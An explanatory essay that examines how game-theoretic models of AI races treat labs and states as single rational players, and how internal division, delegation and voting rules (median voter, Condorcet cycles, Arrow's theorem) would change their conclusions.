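# The unitary rational actor assumption in models of AI competition

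## What does it mean to treat a company or a state as one rational player?

Under the unitary rational actor assumption, economists and scholars of international relations model a company or state as if it were one decision-maker with consistent preferences who picks the best available action. Most models of AI competition use this assumption. They represent a company such as OpenAI, or a country such as China, as a single player that decides how fast to build and how much risk to take. The real decisions come from boards, executives, employees, investors, agencies, legislatures and political leaders, whose aims often differ.

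Scholars have long known that treating a state or company as one rational player is a simplification. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) wrote that standard foreign-policy analysis treats a nation as an agent with one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and a single estimate of the consequences of each. He thought this assumption was fruitful because it reduces the actions of many officials to something an analyst can handle, but he also thought it hid the fact that large organisations and political actors make policy between them. In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) find the same assumption in research on business strategy and report that most economic models of competition give the firm a single objective, profit.

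### The terms of game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game by its players, strategies and payoffs. A player is anyone who makes a choice in the model. A strategy is a plan that fixes what the player will do whenever her turn comes; if everyone moves once and at the same time, it is just an action. A payoff is a number that records how much a player values an outcome. When chance affects the outcome, the player considers the expected payoff, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

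A player's best reply is the strategy that gives her the highest expected payoff, given what the others are doing. If every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, nobody can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, since every player may prefer some other outcome that none of them can reach by moving alone.

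### Unity and rationality

Treating a company or a state as one rational player assumes that it is both unified and rational, and either assumption can fail while the other holds. A unified organisation has one set of preferences. A rational decision-maker ranks outcomes consistently, works out which actions tend to lead to which outcomes, and takes the action that best serves her ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives roughly this definition of rationality, which doesn't require good sense or good aims. A leader who would rather see the world ruined than see a rival win is rational by this standard if she acts consistently on that ranking.

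A group can be divided even when everyone in it is rational. The same entry gives the old example of the Athenian soldiers at the battle of Delium. Each soldier reasons that if the line is going to hold, his own presence hardly matters, and if it is going to break, he will die for nothing by staying. So they all run and the battle is lost, although all of them may have preferred that everyone stand and fight. An observer who treated the army as one player would conclude that it had wanted to retreat. *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter on Econlib by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, describes a group decision as the result of combining separate individual choices through an agreed rule, and sees no reason to expect the results to be as orderly as one person's choices.

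Conversely, a single ruler can be irrational. Suppose she prefers a treaty to a race, a race to a joint research programme, and a joint research programme to a treaty. Whichever she has, she would prefer one of the others, so no set of payoff numbers can represent her preferences. Buchanan and Tullock assume that individuals do not have circular preferences like these, though they concede that the experiments of their day gave mixed results.

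Even a single person can fail to act as one rational player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes an example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a hungry person's health-conscious side wants a granola bar and their taste-conscious side wants chocolate gelato. Both sides would accept orange sherbet as second best. If each insists on its favourite, the person buys nothing, which both sides rank below the sherbet.

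The assumption has a stronger and a weaker reading. Allison quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, for whom rational behaviour meant conscious calculation from an explicit and internally consistent system of values. Few ministries or companies would meet that standard. Many economists require only that a player's choices fit the pattern of maximising something, so a bee or a country can qualify without having thoughts. Under this weaker reading, a company with a quarrelsome board is still one player if its choices are consistent enough over time, and whether they are is an empirical question.

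Analysts also use the assumption to infer an actor's aims from its actions. RAND Corporation Soviet specialists Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush asked why Moscow had put missiles in Cuba and tested each possible aim against the details. They rejected the idea that the Soviets were only probing American intentions, because the Soviets were also installing a longer-range type of missile that cost more and was easier to see. This method is sound if one set of aims lay behind all the details. Allison compares the analyst to someone who watches a chess game on a screen and cannot see who is moving the pieces. The viewer would naturally assume that one player is trying to win, but several people who share control of the pieces might be bargaining over each move. The person who controls a rook might then let a knight be captured because the loss makes the rook more important on its own side.

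### An example race

A small game illustrates what difference the assumption makes. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates for real laboratories.

Two labs are racing to build a powerful AI system. Each chooses Careful or Fast, once, without seeing the other's choice. If both choose the same speed, each wins with probability 0.5. If one is Fast and the other Careful, the Fast lab wins with probability 0.8. A Fast winner causes a disaster with probability 0.2, and a Careful winner never does. If there is no disaster, the winner's payoff is 100 and the loser's is 20. If there is a disaster, both labs get 0.

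If both labs are Careful, each expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If only one is Fast, it wins without a disaster with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and loses without one with probability 0.2, so it expects 64 + 4 = 68. Its Careful rival wins with probability 0.2 and loses without a disaster with probability 0.64, so it expects 20 + 12.8 = 32.8. If both are Fast, the race is even again, but it avoids disaster only with probability 0.8, so each expects 0.8 × 60 = 48.

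| A lab's expected payoff | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is Careful | 60 | 32.8 |
| Lab is Fast | 68 | 48 |

Fast is the better reply in both columns, since 68 beats 60 and 48 beats 32.8. Both labs therefore go Fast and expect 48 each, with a 20 per cent chance of a disaster. If both had been Careful, each would have had 60 and the chance of a disaster would have been zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected.

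### Whose loss value counts

The result depends heavily on the 20. Call this number the loss value, L: what a decision-maker gets if the rival wins and no disaster follows, on a scale where winning is 100 and disaster is 0. The payoffs then become:

- both Careful: 50 + 0.5L each
- Fast against a Careful rival: 64 + 0.2L
- Careful against a Fast rival: 20 + 0.64L
- both Fast: 40 + 0.4L each

Against a Careful rival, Fast is better when 64 + 0.2L exceeds 50 + 0.5L, which is true when L is below about 46.7. Against a Fast rival, Fast is better when 40 + 0.4L exceeds 20 + 0.64L, which is true when L is below about 83.3. These two thresholds divide the example race into three games.

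| Loss value | Careful v. Careful | Fast v. Careful | Careful v. Fast | Fast v. Fast | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 68 | 32.8 | 48 | Always Fast |
| 60 | 80 | 76 | 58.4 | 64 | Match the rival |
| 90 | 95 | 82 | 77.6 | 76 | Always Careful |

Below 46.7, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. Above 83.3, a lab stays Careful even when it knows its rival is going Fast, because going Fast too would add to the danger the rival already creates.

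Between the thresholds, each side does best by matching the other. Both Careful and both Fast are equilibria, but both sides prefer both Careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A lab's best choice here depends on what it expects its rival to do. With L at 60, Careful is worth choosing only if the rival is more than about 58 per cent likely to choose it too. A lab with no idea what its rival will do might treat the two possibilities as equally likely, a rule of thumb that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under the name of indifference. It would then go Fast if its L were below about 63 and stay Careful if it were above. So two labs could both want the safe outcome and still race because neither is sure enough that the other will be Careful.

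L has an exact meaning, which helps us judge how plausible a given value is. Someone with an L of 20 is very reckless, because she regards a safe loss as exactly as good as a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of winning and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Even at the lower threshold of 46.7, she would accept a slightly greater than even chance of disaster to avoid a safe loss. At the upper threshold, she would accept a one in six chance.

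L also combines two attitudes, dislike of the rival and fear of disaster. Suppose a director agrees with her chief executive that winning is worth 100 and losing 20, but values disaster at −900 instead of 0. Rescaled so that disaster is 0 and winning is 100, her value for losing is 100 × 920/1000, or 92. Her payoffs therefore define a different game, although she thinks no better of the rival than the chief executive does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) separates the two attitudes in its model of states, with one variable for the winner's advantage and another for the harm from losing control of the technology.

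Suppose that in one lab the chief executive has an L of 20 and the directors have an L of 90, while everyone at the rival lab has an L of 60. If the chief executive decides, the lab goes Fast, and a rival who knows this goes Fast too. If the directors decide, the lab is Careful, and the rival's best reply is to be Careful as well. The chance of disaster falls from 20 per cent to zero, though the technology, the odds and the rival's preferences have not changed. An analyst who gives the lab a single L is therefore assuming who makes its decisions.

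### Three ways for unity to fail

The members may disagree, the person who acts may not be the person who owns the decision, or someone else may replace the decision-maker.

Disagreement among members is the most obvious problem with treating a group as one player. If a board's three members have loss values of 20, 60 and 90, each has a different view of which game the company is in. The average is about 57, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard game theory offers no way to compare one person's payoffs with another's, so averaging requires a further assumption about how much each person's units count. The rule for combining votes also matters. Csaszar and Eklund point out that two people who would each approve a project half the time will approve it only a quarter of the time if both must agree.

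Delegation causes trouble even when only one person's preferences are supposed to count. Economists call the party that delegates a decision the principal and the party that makes it the agent. Shareholders and managers are the textbook example, and a legislature and the agency that carries out its laws are another. The agent's goals may differ from the principal's. Suppose a principal with an L of 90 hands the choice to an agent with an L of 20, and the rival is Careful. The agent goes Fast because she scores 68 that way and only 60 by being Careful. Her choice lowers the principal's score by 13 points, from 95 to 82.

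The agent may also know more than the principal. Suppose both have an L of 20, but the agent learns that a Fast winner causes a disaster with probability 0.4, twice what the principal believes. Going Fast against a Careful rival is then worth only 52, less than the 60 from staying Careful. A principal who doesn't learn the new probability will still order Fast. An agent who wants to race for her own reasons, such as a bonus or a place in history, has a motive to hide it from him.

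The agent in a principal-agent model is often itself an organisation whose members disagree. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, contrast research that treats a government agency as a unified whole with research on the individuals in it. They prefer the latter because its mechanisms are specific and can be checked, but they grant that the aggregated approach gives a powerful account of how an agency performs overall. A modeller who has divided an organisation into a principal and an agent still has to decide whether to divide the agent as well.

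Changes of leadership undermine the assumption that a state acts as one player over time. The international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau, whom Allison quotes, held that interpreting a country's foreign policy through a rational outline makes it look continuous, whatever the motives and qualities of its successive statesmen. Elections give reason to doubt that continuity. Roussel and colleagues concede that a governing party in the United States also competes to keep the presidency every four years, and that this may pull policy away from the country's long-run interest.

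In the example race, a possible change of leader at one lab can lead the other to go Fast before the change happens. Suppose the heads of two labs both have an L of 60 and have settled on Careful, for 80 each. One head may soon be replaced by someone with an L of 20, who would go Fast. Once the other lab's head puts the chance of that above about 42 per cent, her best reply is to go Fast herself.

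## Which AI race models make this assumption, and what rests on it?

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. The model's players are "teams", which later papers replace with firms or states.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

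In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between teams. The loss value L in the example race equals 100 × (1 − e), so an L of 20 corresponds to an enmity of 0.8.

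In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than seeing a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But its own victory becomes more dangerous, and because it wins with probability 1/n, it loses ε/n in expected payoff. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses total safety (s = 1).

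The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). It rises with enmity. It also rises with the number of teams, because a team in a crowded field seldom wins and so seldom suffers from its own carelessness. It falls as μ grows, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

Information makes matters worse. Teams that know only their own capability take risks if they are weak. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead therefore means a dangerous winner. With μ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

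| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 0.8 | Five teams, e = 0.8 | Two teams, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 75% | 0% |
| Only their own | 63% | 80% | 52% |
| Everybody's | 59% | 79% | 35% |

Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ at 4 and e at 0.4, the chance of disaster falls from about 4 per cent with two teams to about 2 per cent with five.

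Armstrong and colleagues state in one sentence that each team maximises expected utility, and they do not defend this unitary assumption. The refinements they mention include vaguer information and enmities that differ from team to team, but not disagreement within a team. This omission matters for their advice, because they think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. In the model, a merged team has one safety level and one enmity. Two real groups might bring their rivalry into the new organisation, and its safety level would then depend on which group prevailed.

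Other researchers have kept this structure but changed who the players are. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with firms. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states and examines how their technical knowledge, their enmity and the trade-off between safety and performance affect the risks they take. The same algebra applies to a team of ten people, a listed company or a nuclear power, so it does not help decide which of them can sensibly be given a single value of e.

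### Firms that maximise profit

Economists writing about AI races in 2026 mostly modelled the players as firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they shift resources towards speed, so the industry moves faster and AGI is more likely to bring doom when it arrives.

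They also find a critical market size below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, and above which firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Racing can still be rational in that case, because staying out does not protect a firm from a disaster that its rival causes. But people in the same firm may disagree about whether the expected value is negative. A founder who wants to be the one who built AGI might expect to gain from it when the firm's investors expect to lose. The critical size then depends on whose expectations the model uses, while the effect of splitting the industry into more firms depends on them much less.

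After several heads of American AI companies had called for a slower pace, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied when two firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until such a disaster, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

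The result turns on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it would be to race from the safety threshold onwards:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level at the threshold cannot sustain a permanent slow pace.
- If it lies between that number and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as Careful and Fast are in the middle range of the example race.
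- If it is higher still, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

A greater danger makes firms more cautious, as long as they see it. Faster progress in safety and greater patience also favour pacing.

The choice between slowing down and racing can be close. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races, in a case where both equilibria exist. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 per unit of the firm's initial profit flow, and racing on is worth 0.3448. The 1.5 per cent difference is small enough for a manager's private stake in safety or market share to reverse the decision.

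Fudenberg and Koh explicitly assume that firms maximise profit, and that a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits. If firms also counted the losses to society, pacing would be easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though it is unclear what a state would maximise instead of profit.

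They then let each firm hide its progress for a fixed time, as AI companies do when they use models internally before releasing them. In the middle region, the threat of a permanent race now sustains the slow pace. Each firm keeps to it while its rival appears to, and races for ever once it sees the rival speed up. A longer lag lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices. With their illustrative values (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3) and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, their formula implies that pacing fails once a firm can secretly build a lead that raises its profits by more than about 84 per cent. An outside evaluator working inside the company would shorten the lag and so make pacing easier to sustain.

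In this arrangement, a firm knows its own progress exactly and can hold itself to the chosen speed, which is a lot to expect of a real firm's management. If a research group runs ahead without telling the executives, the rival sees the same thing it would have seen if the executives had decided to cheat. Both firms then race from that point on, although nobody in charge of either firm wanted to.

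Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the gap between what labs do separately and what they would do under a common rule. In the model, each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs jointly, they take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance. The model's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates.

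Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and he has to explain why rational labs would go that fast. At that pace, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Labs are impatient, and each bears only part of the hazard it creates, but these two facts would justify passing up a reduction of only 0.0075. Gan attributes the other nine-tenths of the 0.083 to the contest for commercial leadership, and sets the strength of that contest so that putting half its computing power into research is each lab's best choice.

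Like Horelick and Rush on the missiles in Cuba, Gan infers an aim from an action. The inference is wrong if labs move fast for another reason, such as researchers' eagerness to see what the next model will do. In Gan's model, under a policy where every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But labs that were going fast for other reasons might not slow down.

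### States that race or pause

In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of mental work, or to pause. A state that wins after racing loses control of the AI with probability 0.15. The harm from losing control, C, is measured relative to the benefit of a safe win, so a C of 2 means that losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good.

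In one of Roussel and colleagues' cases, the winner takes everything and outcomes depend strongly on capability. For evenly matched states, their formulas give two thresholds in this case. When C is above about 1.6, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses, and when C is above about 8.9, it does best to pause even if its rival races. Below the first threshold both states race, an outcome called Preemption. Between the thresholds they are in a stag hunt, called Trust, and above both they pause, which is called Safe Harmony. In a fourth outcome, Subversion, a state that is ahead pauses while the one behind it races.

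Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see loss of control as more costly, which means a higher C. Much of their evidence is about people other than policymakers: surveys of AI researchers, open letters, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought that AI posed risks to humanity. They grant that such worries do not necessarily change policy, but cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and that year's international summit at Bletchley Park as signs that they did. Public worry still has to influence whoever makes policy before it changes a state's C. If the president's C is 1 and the median voter's is 5, an American decision to race is not evidence that the public underrates the danger. Roussel and colleagues list treating nations as rational actors among their model's limitations.

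Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the assumption explicitly for the sake of argument. Those who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own security. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on the same premises, a race is extremely dangerous. It could provoke a rival into attacking before the project is finished, it raises the risk of losing control of the system, and it could give extreme power to whoever controls the system at home.

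The argument would still work as a criticism of people who hold those premises even if states turned out to be divided. But Katzke and Futerman also conclude that cooperation is achievable, and that conclusion depends on the premises being true. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the last two values, which would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races.) With the corrected values, restraint is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will also show restraint is more than one in nine. This is why they believe that imperfect verification could be enough, and that two states could build trust by showing each other that they are reliably rational. A government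 whose leaders can change at the next election would find that hard to show.

Their conclusions also depend on what a state wants. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A state that considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad goes ahead. But suppose that China would also have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, and that extinction counts as 0 and every good outcome as 100. If an official values Chinese dominance at L, holding back is worth 80 + 0.18L to her and going ahead is worth 90, so she prefers to hold back when L is above about 56. Officials who agree on every probability in the example could therefore still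 disagree about what to do.

Katzke and Futerman count the danger from concentrated power as a loss to the state, but for the project leader or the security officials who would hold that power, it might be a reason to go ahead. The danger therefore deters a race only if the people who decide whether to race would not benefit from that power themselves.

In some models, no catastrophe is large enough to deter the players from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, argues that actors rationally dismantle their safety measures when they see coming second as infinitely bad. It cites the 2024 resignations of safety researchers from leading AI companies, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, as evidence that labs are already giving up safety for speed. The resignations may well be a sign of that, but they also show that people inside these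 companies disagreed about how bad it would be to come second.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that a state that tried to dominate the others through superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres, and that this prospect deters states from trying. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

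For such a threat to work, the threatening state must find out about the project in time, reach a conclusion about what it has found, attack if the project goes ahead, and refrain if it stops. The other state must understand which activity would trigger an attack and be able to make its own companies stop that activity. Both states can have ordinary goals, but each must carry out its own policy and read the other's correctly.

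Katzke and Futerman argue that an attack is a real possibility. A nuclear-armed adversary might judge that it could destroy enough of an American project with a limited strike and keep the war limited. Whether the war stayed limited would depend on how the US government interpreted the strike. If one side's intelligence service disables a data centre as a warning and the other side's generals take it for the start of a war, deterrence has failed, even though both governments may have consistent aims.

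They also list the circumstances in which a state could race without much risk of war: its adversaries do not realise how important superintelligence is, do not know about the project, or expect to win the race themselves. If an adversary's government is divided, each of these could be true of one ministry and false of another. The racing state would then find it very hard to tell in advance whether the threat of war was real.

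### An experiment with one person per company

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides evidence on whether people in a race behave like the players in these models. Participants recruited online each played a company competing with one other company. The analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. After five rounds, each further round ended the game with probability 0.2, so games lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds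 in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play Unsafe less often with a maximum of 90 per cent than with 60, but found no difference. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, and found no sign of that.

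Their positive findings come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest finding is that people responded to their opponents. If a player had just played Safe and was level in the race, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by 84 to 90 per cent, depending on the statistical model. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For a player who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a lead was estimated to raise those odds slightly.

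Each "company" in the experiment was a single person who made every decision, took the whole prize and bore the whole risk. The design therefore guaranteed that each company was a unitary actor, and tested whether it was rational. A player who weighed the expected payoffs would have cared whether the worst risk was 60 or 90 per cent, but the participants seem to have paid more attention to what the other player had just done.

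This applies most directly to a lab where one chief executive alone decides the pace. Other organisations might do better, because they have analysts to work out the odds and colleagues to object, or worse, if the department that most fears falling behind sets the schedule. The experiment provides no evidence on which is more likely, since nobody in it had to persuade anyone else. It also leaves out the shared disaster that is central to the race models, because a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner.

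### What each result requires

Some of these results depend only on a stable objective. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, greater enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, whatever the starting level, so an analyst can predict the direction of the effect without knowing any team's level of enmity. A divided organisation will fit such a prediction if its internal balance of power stays the same when outside conditions change, but not if, for example, news of a rival's progress also gives more influence to the executives who want to go faster.

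Other results depend on each actor having a particular objective. Which of the four outcomes two states reach, or whether firms are in the region where pacing can last, depends on numbers that may differ between people in the same organisation. Results that rest on threats and promises also require reliable execution, meaning that the organisation does what its leaders decided and its rival can recognise this. The table groups the main results by what they require.

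| Model | Player | Result | What it needs | Internal division that would disturb it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Team | Enmity, and usually more teams, raise the risk | Stable objective | Control over safety changes hands as the race tightens |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firm | Splitting the industry moves resources from safety to speed | Stable objective | Power inside a firm shifts when new competitors appear |
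| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firm | Above a critical market size, firms race for a prize with negative expected value | Particular objective | Founders and investors value AGI differently |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Firm | The level of danger decides whether firms race or pace | Particular objective | Managers care about market share or their own tenure more than long-run profit |
| Gan | Lab | Racing takes 18 months, a common rule 69 | Particular objective | Researchers or executives want speed for its own sake |
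| Roussel and colleagues | State | A high enough cost of losing control makes a pause rational | Particular objective | Leaders, officials and voters disagree about that cost |
| Katzke and Futerman | State | Mutual restraint is better than a race and imperfect verification can support it | Particular objective and reliable execution | Those who would control the system at home make the decision |
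| Fudenberg and Koh | Firm | The threat of a race sustains pacing if hidden progress soon comes to light | Reliable execution, given the profit motive | A research group runs ahead of its management |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | State | The threat of sabotage deters a bid for dominance | Reliable execution | Agencies act, or read the other side's actions, separately |

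## When can a divided group be modelled as one player?

Under the weaker reading of the assumption, a divided group counts as one player as long as its choices are consistent. According to Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on international relations, a modeller can treat actors as maximising utility by assuming only that their preferences are not circular. Calculations that involve probabilities, like those in the example race, also require consistent attitudes to gambles. Whether a group meets this standard depends on how its members disagree and how they settle the disagreement.

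### A board that acts like its middle member

Suppose a lab's three directors have loss values of 20, 60 and 90, and they set its speed in the example race by majority vote. Each director votes for the speed that gives her the higher expected payoff.

| Rival's speed | Director with L = 20 | Director with L = 60 | Director with L = 90 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Fast | Careful | Careful | Careful |
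| Fast | Fast | Fast | Careful | Fast |

One player with an L of 60 would make the same choices as the board, whether or not the board knows what the rival will do. An outsider who saw only the lab's speed could not tell that three people had chosen it. If the directors agree on how likely the rival is to be Careful, those with an L below some cut-off vote Fast and those above it vote Careful. The middle director, whose L is 60, is therefore always on the winning side. At even odds the cut-off is again about 63, so the board goes Fast. If the rival is 70 per cent likely to be Careful, the cut-off falls to about 56 and the board stays Careful.

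This is an instance of the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) says that the number of voters must be odd and their preferences must be single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it. Majority votes between pairs of options then produce a consistent ranking. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourite points.

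For example, suppose three directors want one, four and twelve months of safety testing before a release. In a majority vote, four months beats one because the director who wants twelve also supports it, and beats twelve because the director who wants one also supports it. With an even number of voters, ties can make the group's ranking inconsistent. Adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking would solve this, as would a standing rule that ties go to the longer delay.

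The board's choices follow its directors' median L, which can differ from their average. Their average is about 57, which happens to lead to the same choices. But if a director with an L of 50 replaced the one with 90, the average would fall to about 43, and a single player with that L would always go Fast. The board's median would be 50, so it would still match its rival.

An average is the right summary if the directors bargain and settle on the speed with the highest sum of their payoffs, weighted by influence. In the example race every payoff is linear in L, so this board acts like one player whose L is the weighted average. This holds only while the weights stay fixed. If news of a rival's progress raises the influence of the director with an L of 20 from a third to 60 per cent, and the other two share the rest equally, the average falls to 42. The lab then goes Fast whatever the rival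 does, although no director has changed her mind.

### Three factions in a circle

When a group has three options, majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a government has three equally sized factions and must choose between sprinting to superintelligence, pausing alone, and signing a treaty that limits both sides.

- The hawks rank the options sprint, pause, treaty. If they can't sprint, they prefer a pause they can end at will to a treaty that binds them.
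- The safety officials rank them pause, treaty, sprint.
- The diplomats rank them treaty, sprint, pause. If there is no treaty, they would rather race than stand still while the rival catches up.

Sprint beats pause, pause beats treaty, and treaty beats sprint, each by two factions to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Whatever the government chooses, a majority of the factions would prefer something else, so an analyst cannot model the government as one player.

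The person who sets the order of the votes then decides the outcome, because the option that enters last always wins. If the first vote is between sprint and pause, sprint wins and then loses to treaty. If the first vote is between pause and treaty, pause wins and then loses to sprint.

Factions that see this coming can vote tactically, but the agenda still affects the outcome. If the first vote is between sprint and pause, the hawks can see that a win for sprint would lead to a treaty, their worst outcome. They therefore vote for pause, which then beats treaty. A chair who wants a treaty can instead open with pause against treaty. The safety officials then vote for treaty, because pause would lose to sprint in the second round.

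A rival that saw this government switch from pursuing a treaty to racing to develop AI might conclude that its aims had changed, even though the only difference was who chaired the meeting.

Black's theorem does not apply to these factions because their preferences are not single-peaked. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement of the options along a line would make them single-peaked. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. But each of these options is some faction's worst, so none can go in the middle.

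Cycles need not be common. Three voters can rank three options without ties in 216 combinations, 12 of which produce a cycle. If every combination is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is one in 18, though the rankings of real factions are not random.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better than majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, and set five conditions:

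- The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- It must always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group must too.
- There must be no person whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two.

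Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options.

The theorem shows that no rule of this kind can guarantee consistency for every combination of members' preferences. It does not show that boards and governments are usually inconsistent. When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting avoids cycles and can meet the other conditions. The theorem also does not apply when there are only two options, which is one reason the three directors in the example race can be modelled as one player.

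An organisation can also get a consistent ranking by giving up one of Arrow's conditions. If a chief executive decides everything, the company's ranking is hers. But a "dictator" in Arrow's sense need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and adopts the views of whoever is nearest to him. When the committee votes by majority, he is always on the winning side. So if a lab's policy always matches one director's opinions, she may control the lab, or she may just adopt the majority's opinions.

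Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to require consistency only of the group's strict preferences and allow its ties to be inconsistent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, the only additional rules this allows give each member of some subgroup a veto. The group strictly prefers one option to another when everyone in the subgroup does, and never when any of them strictly prefers the reverse. Such a group avoids cycles but has no strict preference on most contested questions, so a model that gives it a definite goal will predict more activity than occurs.

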